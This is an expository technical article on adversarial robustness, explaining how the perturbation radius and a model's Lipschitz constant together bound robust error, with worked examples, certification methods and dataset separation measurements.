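# Perturbation radius and Lipschitz constant as joint conditions for low robust generalization error

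## Robust error, perturbation radius and Lipschitz constant

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its error stays low even when an adversary moves every input a short distance in the most damaging direction. The perturbation radius, ρ, is the largest distance the adversary may move an input. The Lipschitz constant, L, measures how steep the model is. It is the smallest number such that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. An adversary with radius ρ can therefore shift the output by at most Lρ. For example, if L is 2 and ρ is 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.2.

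A model can be too flat to predict well, even though a small L looks desirable on this account. Suppose the correct output is −1 at one input and +1 at another input half a unit away. Any model that gets both right must change its output by 2 over a distance of 0.5, so its L is at least 4. For a given radius, we therefore need to know how large L can be before small changes to the input spoil the model's predictions, and how large it must be for the model to predict well. The minimum L depends largely on the true function that the model has to learn, whose Lipschitz constant is K.

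### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered almost imperceptibly so that a neural network misclassified it. They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a hardly visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed that the perturbations are deliberately worst-case and that the network often misclassifies the altered images with high confidence. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, that produces a wrong output.

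Definitions of robust error take the worst point near each input instead of an average over nearby points, because a model's behaviour under random noise is a poor guide to its behaviour under attack. One network that Szegedy and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, adversarial changes averaging about 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image, while larger random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

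### Clean error and robust error

Let f be a model with a numerical output, x an input and y its label. The clean squared loss is (f(x) − y)², and the clean error is the average of this loss over unperturbed inputs. For the robust version, Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take the largest loss that the adversary can cause within the radius:

robust loss at (x, y) = sup { (f(x′) − y)² : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ }

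The symbol "sup" (supremum) means the least upper bound, in practice the worst value, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the original and the perturbed input. The robust error is the average of this loss. It is called the robust training error when the average is over the training set, and the robust test error when it is over the population the data come from. Researchers estimate the robust test error on held-out examples.

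Suppose f(x) = 3x, so the Lipschitz constant L is 3, and the input is 0.5, the label 1.4 and the perturbation radius ρ 0.1. The model outputs 1.5, so the clean loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The adversary can choose any input from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives outputs from 1.2 to 1.8. The loss is highest at 0.6, where it is 0.4² = 0.16. The perturbation has increased the gap between output and label by Lρ = 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.4. The increase is at most Lρ for any input, and averaging over many inputs gives a general inequality between clean and robust error.

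*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's robust error as the probability that at least one permitted perturbation leads to a wrong label. If a classifier mislabels 6 of 100 unperturbed images, and another 30 lie within ρ of a point that it mislabels, its clean error is 6% and its robust error is 36%. Robust error is never below clean error, because the adversary may leave the input unchanged, and it never decreases as ρ grows.

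### Robust test error and the robust gap

Authors use "robust generalization error" to mean either the robust test error or the robust gap, which is the robust test error minus the robust training error. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) avoids the ambiguity with the term "robust generalization gap". Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, write only that the "generalization error" of robustly trained models is much larger than that of ordinary ones. Mandal and colleagues, whose preprint connects the radius with L, describe robust generalization as a gap but state their conclusion in terms of a low "robust generalization error".

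A model can have a robust generalization gap of zero and still be useless. Suppose that the labels are −1 and +1, equally often, and that a model outputs 0 for every input. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so no perturbation can change its output, and its squared loss is exactly 1 on every example, perturbed or not, in the training set or outside it. The robust gap is therefore zero. A classifier that always answers +1 also has a small gap but a high error. Schmidt and colleagues point out that it is perfectly robust on one class and always wrong on the other, which gives a robust error of one half. On a training set of 10,000 examples, its robust training error would typically differ from one half by only about half a percentage point.

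The gap can also be large when the training result is excellent. In 2018 experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, a network fitted the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, even under attack. It reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points lower. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave around 90% robust test accuracy and a small gap. The gap can also widen during training. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) describes robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy starts to fall after a certain point while robust training accuracy is still rising. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) compares this with ordinary overfitting, in which the training procedure exploits differences between a finite sample and the population.

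Robust test error equals robust training error plus the robust gap, so a theorem that bounds only the gap cannot establish that a model is robust. A proof of robustness must also show that the robust training error is low, which it usually isn't for a very flat model.

### Noise level and margin

The noise level, σ², is the expected variance of the label given the input, which is the part of the squared error that no function of the input can remove. If every input has the label +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the best prediction is the mean, 0.8, and the noise level is 0.36, so no model can have a clean error below 0.36 on new data. A model that memorises every training label has a training error of 0, but only by fitting noise. Memorising tends to require a steep function, since two neighbouring inputs may have opposite labels purely by chance.

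In classification, the margin measures how far a right answer is from a wrong one. A classifier with several classes gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the right class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the margin is 2. With two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign determines the class, and the margin of a correct answer is the score's absolute value.

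The margin and the Lipschitz constant L together give a safe radius, within which no perturbation can change the decision. In the two-class case, a score of 2 and an L of 4 mean that an input has to move at least 0.5 before the sign can change. With several classes there is an extra factor, because an adversary may lower the leading score and raise a rival's at the same time. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that under Euclidean distance the decision cannot change as long as the perturbation is shorter than the margin divided by √2·L. For a margin of 2 and an L of 4, that is about 0.35.

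### Global and local Lipschitz constants

The L defined so far is global, so it must hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs far from any real data. A local Lipschitz constant only has to hold for pairs of inputs close to a given point. For example, the function max(0, 10x) has a global constant of 10, but it is flat within 0.5 of the input −1, so its local constant there is 0. An adversary who can move that input by at most 0.5 cannot change the output. The local constant gives a tighter guarantee than the global one, but only for perturbations that stay within the neighbourhood where it holds.

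For real networks, neither the safe perturbation radius nor the Lipschitz constant is easy to obtain. Szegedy and colleagues bounded a network's Lipschitz constant from above by multiplying the constants of its layers. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, they computed bounds between 2.75 and 11. The product is roughly 790,000, which implies a safe radius of practically zero. They noted that a sufficiently small upper bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021, *Pay attention to your loss*), so no efficient general method is known. Some architectures have no finite global constant. Luo and colleagues list the standard dot-product attention layer, the core component of transformers, among these. For such architectures, a finite constant can be given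 only on a bounded region.

### Units and norms

A Lipschitz constant is measured in units of output per unit of input, so a value such as L = 10 means little without those units. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes L ten times as large, but it does the same to every margin, so the classifier's decisions and the perturbations needed to change them stay the same. Béthune and colleagues show that dividing any network's scores by its L likewise gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. A cap on L alone therefore does not limit how intricate a classifier's decision boundary can be. To illustrate this, they trained a network with a constant of at most 1 until it reproduced 99.96% of a set of random labels for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes.

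The units of the input affect L and ρ separately, but not their product Lρ. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 becomes a radius of 8, and L shrinks by a factor of 255. Whether Lρ is small depends on the scale of the output. In regression, the labels set that scale. If they run from −1 to +1, an Lρ of 0.02 is negligible and an Lρ of 2 spans the whole range. In classification, the margins set the scale. The training loss also matters, since many losses reward larger scores. Béthune and colleagues show that, for the usual cross-entropy loss, multiplying the scores by a "temperature" inside the loss has the same effect as changing the permitted L, so a limit of 1 can be strict or lenient depending on the temperature.

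Distances also depend on the norm used to measure a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) can change every coordinate by that amount, and the Euclidean length of such a change is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, so a guarantee for the ℓ2 ball also covers the ℓ∞ ball. A guarantee for the ℓ∞ ball does not cover the ℓ2 ball, because an ℓ2 adversary with radius 1.74 can, for instance, change a single coordinate from 0 to 1, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

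The same factor of √3,072, about 55, applies to the Lipschitz constant L. A model with an L of 1 in the ℓ2 norm may have an L of up to about 55 in the ℓ∞ norm. Multiplying a radius ρ in one norm by a Lipschitz constant in another can therefore make an estimate of Lρ wrong by a factor of 55 on small images, and by more on larger ones.

### Two ways of training for robustness

Adversarial training starts from the radius ρ. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as two nested problems: find the perturbation within ρ that maximizes the loss, and find the model parameters that minimize this maximum loss on average. For the inner problem, the paper uses projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within ρ of the training input, takes small steps in a direction that raises the loss, and returns to the permitted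 region whenever a step leaves it. The training procedure then updates the model on the perturbed input, without explicitly limiting L. Whether the inner search finds the worst point is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers, though they grant that isolated worse points could exist. Luo and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as lacking formal guarantees. A robust error measured by attack is a lower bound on the true robust error, because a better attack might find more mistakes.

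Lipschitz-constrained networks limit L by design. Each layer has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. One technique, spectral normalization, divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Another keeps the matrices close to orthogonal, so that they preserve lengths. The functions between the layers also matter. Luo and colleagues explain that the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, loses part of the signal at every layer and leaves the network flatter than the constraint requires. GroupSort avoids this loss because it only sorts values within small groups. For a two-class network of this kind, the size of the score is a safe radius, which can be computed in a single evaluation without any attack. Counting every input that is misclassified or has a score of size at most ρ gives the certified error at radius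 ρ, an upper bound on robust error that may be pessimistic. Such networks can also classify well. Béthune and colleagues prove that a function with a constant of 1 can separate any two classes that lie a positive distance apart, and their small constrained network reached 88.2% clean validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen temperature or margin in the loss.

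## The range of Lipschitz constants that suits a given radius

Suppose for now that we know the population, so no error comes from having too few examples. The upper limit on the Lipschitz constant L is the largest value that guarantees low robust error at perturbation radius ρ. The lower limit is the smallest value at which a model can fit the target. The upper limit falls as ρ grows, and beyond some radius it is below the lower limit.

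### The ceiling under squared loss

An adversary can increase the gap between output and label by at most Lρ. The first lemma of the 2026 preprint *Does Order Matter* turns this into a bound on average error. The lemma concerns the training set, but its derivation doesn't depend on the data being a sample, so the bound also holds for the population.

Let e be the gap |f(x) − y| at the unperturbed input. For any x′ within ρ of x, the triangle inequality gives

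|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ e + Lρ

The right-hand side is the same for every permitted x′, so the robust loss is at most (e + Lρ)² = e² + 2Lρ·e + L²ρ². Now average over the population. The average of e² is the clean error. The average of e is at most the square root of the clean error, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Therefore

robust error ≤ (√clean error + Lρ)²

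The robust error is at most τ if Lρ ≤ √τ − √(clean error). For a clean error of 0.01, a tolerance τ of 0.09 and a radius ρ of 0.1, this gives 0.1L ≤ 0.3 − 0.1, so L can be as high as 2. Halving the radius doubles this limit to 4. For a less accurate model with a clean error of 0.04, the limit at the original radius is 1.

Label noise lowers the upper limit on Lρ because the clean error cannot fall below σ². If a label is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, σ² is 0.36. A tolerance of 0.49 then requires Lρ ≤ 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, although it exceeds the noise by 0.13. Without noise, a tolerance of 0.13 would allow Lρ up to 0.36. The difference comes from the middle term, 2Lρ·e, because the same shift in the output adds more squared loss where the output is already far from the label.

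The inequality can be loose for two reasons. First, it uses a gap of 0.6 between prediction and label, while the average gap in this example is only 0.36. The best prediction, 0.8, misses nine labels in ten by 0.2 and the tenth by 1.8. Even if the adversary could exploit the full slope at every input, the tolerance of 0.49 would allow an Lρ of about 0.15 instead of 0.1. Second, most models reach their steepest slope at only a few inputs.

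Linear models have no slack of this second kind. For a prediction xᵀβ, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) gives the worst squared loss at each example exactly:

(|y − xᵀβ| + ρ‖β‖_q)²

The model's Lipschitz constant is ‖β‖_q, where the ℓq norm is dual to the adversary's norm. If the weights are 3 and 4, the constant is 5 for an ℓ2 adversary, the Euclidean length of the weights. For an ℓ∞ adversary it is 7, their sum, because the adversary can move both coordinates by the full radius. The proof first shows that no perturbation can change the output by more than ρ‖β‖_q, then constructs one that changes it by exactly that amount. The formula also implies that the error is convex in β, so the weights on any straight line that meet a given error tolerance form an interval.

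### The ceiling for classifiers

For classifiers, the margin limits how large L can be, since it must exceed Lρ for a single score and √2·Lρ for a vector of scores in the ℓ2 norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derive the factor √2 in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If a perturbation lowers the right class's score by a and raises the best rival's by b, the margin shrinks by a + b. The Lipschitz constant limits the length of the change in the whole vector, so √(a² + b²) ≤ Lρ. The sum a + b is therefore at most √2·Lρ, and the maximum occurs when a = b. The bound still holds if a different rival takes the lead, because the highest rival score cannot rise by more than the largest rise of any single rival.

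Luo and colleagues extend the result to other norms. If an ℓp norm measures both the perturbation and the change in the scores, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p). The factor is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞, where every score can change by the full Lρ at once.

Using a single Lipschitz constant for all the scores can understate the safe radius, because two scores often rise and fall together. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore also give a version that treats each pair of classes separately. It multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. Suppose the earlier layers have a constant of 1 and the weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "dog". These vectors are 0.63 apart, so the difference between the two scores changes by at most 0.63 per unit of input, and no perturbation smaller than 1.58 can overturn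 a lead of 1. The last layer can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.34. Multiplying the lead's safe radius out from that constant and the factor √2 instead gives 1/(1.34 × √2), or 0.53, which is a third as large.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses such pairwise bounds in a program written in Dafny, a language that supports machine-checked proofs of correctness. The program computes a bound for every pair of scores in advance, then checks for each prediction whether the top class's lead over each other class exceeds ρ times the bound for that pair.

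These certificates limit the robust error of a classifier. Suppose we can tolerate an error of 5% at a radius of 0.1, and 95% of inputs have a margin of at least 1. Then any L below 10 is low enough if the classifier outputs a single score, and any L below about 7.1 is low enough if it outputs a vector of scores. This calculation treats the margins as fixed, but a model cannot have large margins with an arbitrarily small L.

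### The floor for separated classes

If two classes with labels +1 and −1 have half-separation h, the closest inputs of opposite classes are 2h apart. A model that outputs the correct label at both inputs changes its output by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant L is at least 1/h.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, construct a function that needs no more than this:

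f(x) = (distance from x to the −1 class − distance from x to the +1 class) / 2h

The distance from x to a class is the distance to its nearest member. When x moves, each of the two distances changes by at most the length of the move, so their difference changes by at most twice that length. Dividing the difference by 2h therefore gives an L of at most 1/h. For an input of the +1 class, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2h, so the score is at least 1. By the same argument, every input of the −1 class has a score of −1 or less. Inputs more than 2h from the other class score above 1 or below −1, but we can cut the function off at these values without making it steeper. The resulting function equals the label on every input, so its clean error is 0.

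A perturbation of length ρ changes this function by at most ρ/h, which is less than 1 if ρ is below h, so no score changes sign and every decision stays the same. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier makes no errors under attack. For more than two classes, their classifier divides the distance to each class by h and picks the class with the smallest result. For each input, this result is 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation shorter than h changes each result by less than 1, so the correct class still has the smallest.

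Scores of ±1 thus give both limits. The model can fit the labels only if L is at least 1/h, and its decisions are certain to survive if L is below 1/ρ:

1/h ≤ L < 1/ρ

A Lipschitz constant L can satisfy both conditions only if the radius ρ is smaller than the half-separation h. With a half-separation of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, L must be at least 2 and less than 10. If L is 2, a perturbation can reduce a score of 1 to 0.8. If L is 9, it can reduce the score to 0.1, which still gives the correct class. If the radius is 0.6, the adversary can move the two closest inputs of opposite classes to their midpoint. A model has only one output there, so it must misclassify one of them.

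For a multi-class problem or a complicated boundary, the construction is an existence proof, because it needs the distance to every input that could occur in each class and a learner only has a sample. Yang and colleagues note that it resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest known example, but that the two differ on a finite sample. The construction also does not cover overlapping classes, for which h is 0 and 1/h has no finite value.

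The floor on L also depends on the closest pair, even if such pairs are rare. Suppose 99% of inputs lie at −2 or +2 and 1% at −0.5 or +0.5, each labeled by its sign (−1 or +1). The half-separation h is 0.5, so a perfect fit requires an L of at least 2. The line f(x) = x/2 has an L of 0.5. It fits the common inputs exactly and gives the rare ones scores of ±0.25, so it classifies every input correctly with a clean error of about 0.006. If some clean error is acceptable, L can therefore be considerably smaller than 1/h.

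### How the loss and the scale of the scores affect the floor

The lower bound of 1/h on L assumes that the model has to output −1 and +1. There is no such bound under the 0–1 loss, which only counts wrong decisions, because scaling the scores down lowers L without changing any decision or safe radius. With h = 0.5, dividing the scores in the construction above by 100 reduces L from 2 to 0.02, and larger divisors bring L arbitrarily close to 0.

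What survives is a limit on L relative to the margin. If the scores are +m and −m, the same calculation gives

1/h ≤ L/m < 1/ρ

and rescaling leaves L/m unchanged. The requirement that ρ be below h therefore does not depend on the loss or on the scale. For the same reason, we cannot compare two classifiers by L alone. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* recommends its precomputed Lipschitz bounds as a global measure of robustness, with smaller bounds indicating a more robust network. This holds only for networks whose scores have the same scale.

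Losses that penalize small margins put a lower bound on L itself. The squared loss penalizes them through its fixed targets of ±1. The hinge loss, max(0, m − y·f(x)), is zero once the margin reaches a chosen value m, and a model needs an L of at least m/h to bring it to zero on every input. If a network's L cannot exceed 1 and h is 0.5, the network can reach a margin of 0.5 on every input but not a margin of 1. It may classify every input correctly with either value of m, but with m = 1 its loss stays above zero.

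The cross-entropy loss for a single score, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), keeps falling as a correct score grows but never reaches zero. Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, −1 and +1, labeled −1 and +1. A line through the origin with any positive slope classifies both correctly, and its threshold lies at 0, a distance of 1 from each. The loss is about 0.31 at a slope of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making the line steeper, without changing any decision or safe radius. The paper proves that if a sequence of networks brings the cross-entropy on such a training set to zero, their Lipschitz constants must grow without limit.

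An adversary with a radius of 0.1 reduces the score at +1 from L to 0.9L, but the loss still falls as L increases. In this example, keeping the robust cross-entropy below any small tolerance requires a minimum L but imposes no maximum. Béthune and colleagues observed similar growth in an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits. The spectral norm of its weights, which measures how far they can stretch a vector, grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at around 99%.

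*LiST* (2026) argues that a rigid cap on L often prevents a network from producing margins large enough for certification. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) proves a safe radius inversely proportional to L, which favours a small L, but warns that a smaller L constrains the network more and may reduce accuracy. Its training procedure penalizes a network for exceeding a target L. On all three datasets, lower targets left a larger penalty at the end of training, while with targets of about 0.7 or more the penalty fell below 0.0001 and often to zero. We would expect this if fitting the data required a minimum L, but a remaining penalty does not prove that the target was unreachable, because the penalty is only one term in the training loss. The 0.7 threshold also depends on the model's scale and would differ for other classifiers.

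### Steep slopes away from the data

The ceiling is a sufficient condition, and a model can exceed it by any factor and still be robust. Suppose the −1 class occupies all inputs up to −0.5 and the +1 class all inputs from 0.5 upwards, so that h is 0.5. Consider the function 100x, cut off at −1 and +1, which rises between −0.01 and 0.01 and is flat everywhere else. Its L is 100, ten times the ceiling of 10 for a radius of 0.1. An adversary with that radius can bring no input closer to 0 than 0.4, where the function is still flat. The outputs therefore don't change, and the robust error is zero under both the 0–1 loss and the squared loss.

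A flatter function can do worse. The line 2x, cut off in the same way, has the smallest L that fits the labels. An adversary can move the input 0.5 to 0.4, where the output is 0.8 and the squared loss 0.04. To have no robust squared loss at all, the function must already equal −1 and +1 at the points that the adversary can reach. The closest of these are 2(h − ρ) apart, so L must be at least 1/(h − ρ), which is 2.5 in this example. If the robust squared loss at each input may be as high as τ, with τ below 1, the outputs at those points have to be at least 1 − √τ in size, and the requirement becomes

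L ≥ (1 − √τ)/(h − ρ)

A tolerance of 0.04 requires an L of at least 2, and a tolerance of 0.25 requires at least 1.25. Unlike the floor of 1/h, this floor rises with the radius, because the model has to change from −1 to +1 in a narrower gap. The following values are for a half-separation of 0.5.

| Radius ρ | Smallest L that outputs every clean label exactly, 1/h | L below which decisions are certain to survive, 1/ρ | Smallest L with no robust squared loss, 1/(h − ρ) |
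|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |

At a radius of 0.25 (half of h) or more, every function with zero robust squared loss violates the ceiling L < 1/ρ. A designer who enforces this ceiling on the whole function still gets correct decisions, but has to accept some squared loss in the scores.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a bound on the local Lipschitz constant within radius ρ is enough to certify an individual prediction. In the step example, this constant is 0 at every input in either class. Yang and colleagues illustrate the same point with two boundaries that both separate the data. One avoids the balls around the inputs, and the other cuts through them, so it has high clean accuracy but is vulnerable to attack.

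Computing a local Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-complete, according to *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), so that paper uses an upper bound. It finds the units whose output is constant under every permitted perturbation. For instance, a ReLU unit whose input stays negative throughout the ball always outputs 0 there, so it cannot pass any change on to the next layer. Leaving such units out gives a bound that is provably tighter than the global one, but it must be recomputed for every input, whereas a global bound is computed once for the whole network.

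In principle, a global ceiling on the Lipschitz constant does not restrict which decisions a model can make. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that if a model's local constants suffice to certify a set of inputs, there is another model whose global constant certifies the same inputs. In the step example, the line 2x is such a model. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function with the same boundary has scores from which a Lipschitz certificate gives the exact safe radius. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues explicitly construct such a function, the signed distance function. Its absolute value at each input is the distance to the boundary, and its sign gives the class. Its L is 1, so margin/L is exactly how far an adversary has to move the input. All three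 results show only that such functions exist. A particular network may be unable to represent them, and training may not find them.

A third source of slack in ordinary networks is that nobody knows the exact L. Tsuzuku and colleagues separated the sources of slack in a small image classifier trained without any Lipschitz control. Their computed upper bound on L was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. The global constant was only 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest successful perturbation their attack found was 1.82 times the margin divided by the local constant. Together, these factors made the certified radius about 80 times smaller than the perturbation that fooled the network. Nearly all of the gap came from computing L, and very little from steep regions far from the data. After training with a penalty based on the Lipschitz bound, the three factors were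 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The split between the factors is approximate because the estimates of the true constants are lower bounds, taken from the steepest slopes the researchers found.

### A regression example

In regression, the range of suitable constants can be very narrow, because there is no gap between classes where the model can change steeply. Suppose the target is y = x, with Lipschitz constant K = 1, and the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1 with no noise. Let the model be f(x) = ax with a ≥ 0, so that L = a. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) studies the same kind of robust error for linear models with many input variables, under a Gaussian distribution.

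At an input x, the line misses the target by |1 − a|·|x|, and the adversary can add aρ to this gap. The robust loss is therefore (|1 − a|·|x| + aρ)². Over the interval, the average of |x| is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, which gives

robust error = (1 − a)²/3 + |1 − a|·aρ + a²ρ²

The first term is the clean error. The last is the error the adversary would cause in a model with the same slope but no clean error. The middle term appears because we square the sum of the two effects.

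| Slope a (= L) | Clean error | Robust error at ρ = 0.1 | Robust error at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.143 |
| 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 1.1 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| 1.2 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.119 |

Suppose we can tolerate an error of 0.04. Without an adversary, any slope between about 0.65 and 1.35 meets this tolerance. At a radius of 0.1, solving the equation for a gives a range of about 0.78 to 1.16. At 0.15, the range is 0.87 to 1.08. At 0.2, only a slope of exactly 1 meets the tolerance, and at any larger radius no slope does. The range is symmetric around 1 without an adversary, but at a radius of 0.1 it extends further below 1 than above it. Lines that are too flat or too steep both fit badly, but steeper lines are also more sensitive to perturbations.

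At a radius of 0.1, the general inequality Lρ ≤ √τ − √clean error holds for slopes between about 0.79 and 1.15. This range is about 0.01 narrower at each end than the exact one, because the line's error varies in size across inputs.

The target sets the limit on the radius, and replacing the line with a curve would hardly help. An adversary can move the inputs x and x + 2ρ to the same midpoint, where the model has a single output. The two labels are 2ρ apart, so the two robust losses average at least ρ² whatever the output is. Only inputs near the ends of the interval may be left unpaired, so a curve could do slightly better than a line. If the target were y = 2x, the two labels would be twice as far apart. The lowest robust error of any line would then be 4ρ² at these radii, and the largest radius compatible with a tolerance of 0.04 would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

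At much larger radii, fitting the target no longer gives the lowest robust error. The best slope remains 1 up to a radius of 0.5, then falls quickly to 0 at a radius of 2/3, where the best line is constant and has an error of 1/3. Similarly, Tsuzuku and colleagues say that if their training procedure for classifiers has to guarantee an extremely large safe radius, constant functions become optimal.

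## How large a radius the data allow

In the regression example, no slope could meet the error tolerance once the perturbation radius ρ exceeded 0.2. Classification data also limit the radius, whatever the model's Lipschitz constant L. The limit depends on the distances between classes, on how many inputs of different classes the adversary can make identical, and on how much an image can change before it shows something else.

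### Measured distances between classes

A classifier with no robust errors exists whenever ρ is smaller than the half-separation h. To check whether real data meet this condition, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). Half of the smallest distance in each dataset is an estimate of h.

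| Dataset | Common radius ρ | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Estimated h | h/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

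The estimated h exceeds the common radius in all four datasets, though not by much for SVHN. The estimates exclude three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples, because one image appears more than once with different labels and another is extremely noisy. They also exclude a few images from Restricted ImageNet, which has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. With the SVHN duplicates included, h is 0, and every classifier makes at least one error on the training set at any radius.

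A sample can only overestimate the separation of the population, because further examples may add closer pairs but cannot remove any. The overestimate can be large when there are many coordinates. Suppose we generate 50,000 images of pure noise, drawing each of 3,072 values uniformly from 0 to 1, and assign each label by coin toss. The two classes overlap completely, so no classifier can have an error below 50% on new data. Yet the closest two images with different labels would typically be about 0.92 apart, more than four times the distance in CIFAR-10. Two of these images lie within a distance s only if all 3,072 values differ by at most s, which has probability (2s − s²)^3,072. For s = 0.9, that is about 4 in 100 trillion, so a pair that close is very unlikely to appear among the sample's roughly 600 million pairs with different labels.

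The test images provide some direct evidence about new data. None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 lies within 2ρ, or about 0.06, of a training image of another class. If the test images are independent draws, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of new images lie that close to one. This estimate covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, and other possible images of a different class could be closer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect robustness on the population, but they argue that any close pairs are rare enough not to show up in the test sets.

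Separation also does not guarantee that a learner can find a robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of distributions. Every distribution in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning algorithm always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy. But any learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged across the family, is below 51%.

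### The error that overlap makes unavoidable

If two inputs with different labels are at most 2ρ apart, the adversary can move both to the same point, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses such pairs to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve on two equally common classes.

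In this example, six inputs lie on a line. Those at −0.8, 0.8 and 4.9 have the label −1, and those at 0, 4 and 6 have the label +1. With a radius of 0.5, inputs of different classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart. There are three conflicts: 0 with −0.8, 0 with 0.8, and 4 with 4.9. If each input can be used only once, we can form at most two conflicting pairs, because 0 is in two of the three conflicts. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair, so the robust error is at least 2/6, or 33%. A classifier that answers −1 below 2 and +1 above 2 achieves this minimum, with errors only at 0 and 4.9.

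The floor on the error rises with the radius. At a radius of 0.3 there are no conflicts and the floor is 0. It rises to 1/6 at 0.4 and to 1/3 at 0.45. At 1.6 we can match all six inputs into conflicting pairs, and the floor reaches 1/2, which a constant answer also achieves.

The general result uses optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving an input onto an input of the other class costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

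lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2

In the example, two of the three moves are free, so C is 1/3 and the floor is again 1/3. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that there is always a classifier that reaches the floor. For a finite sample, this is essentially the classical graph theorem that the largest number of conflicting pairs sharing no input equals the smallest number of inputs we must give up to remove every conflict. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive bounds that hold for every classifier.

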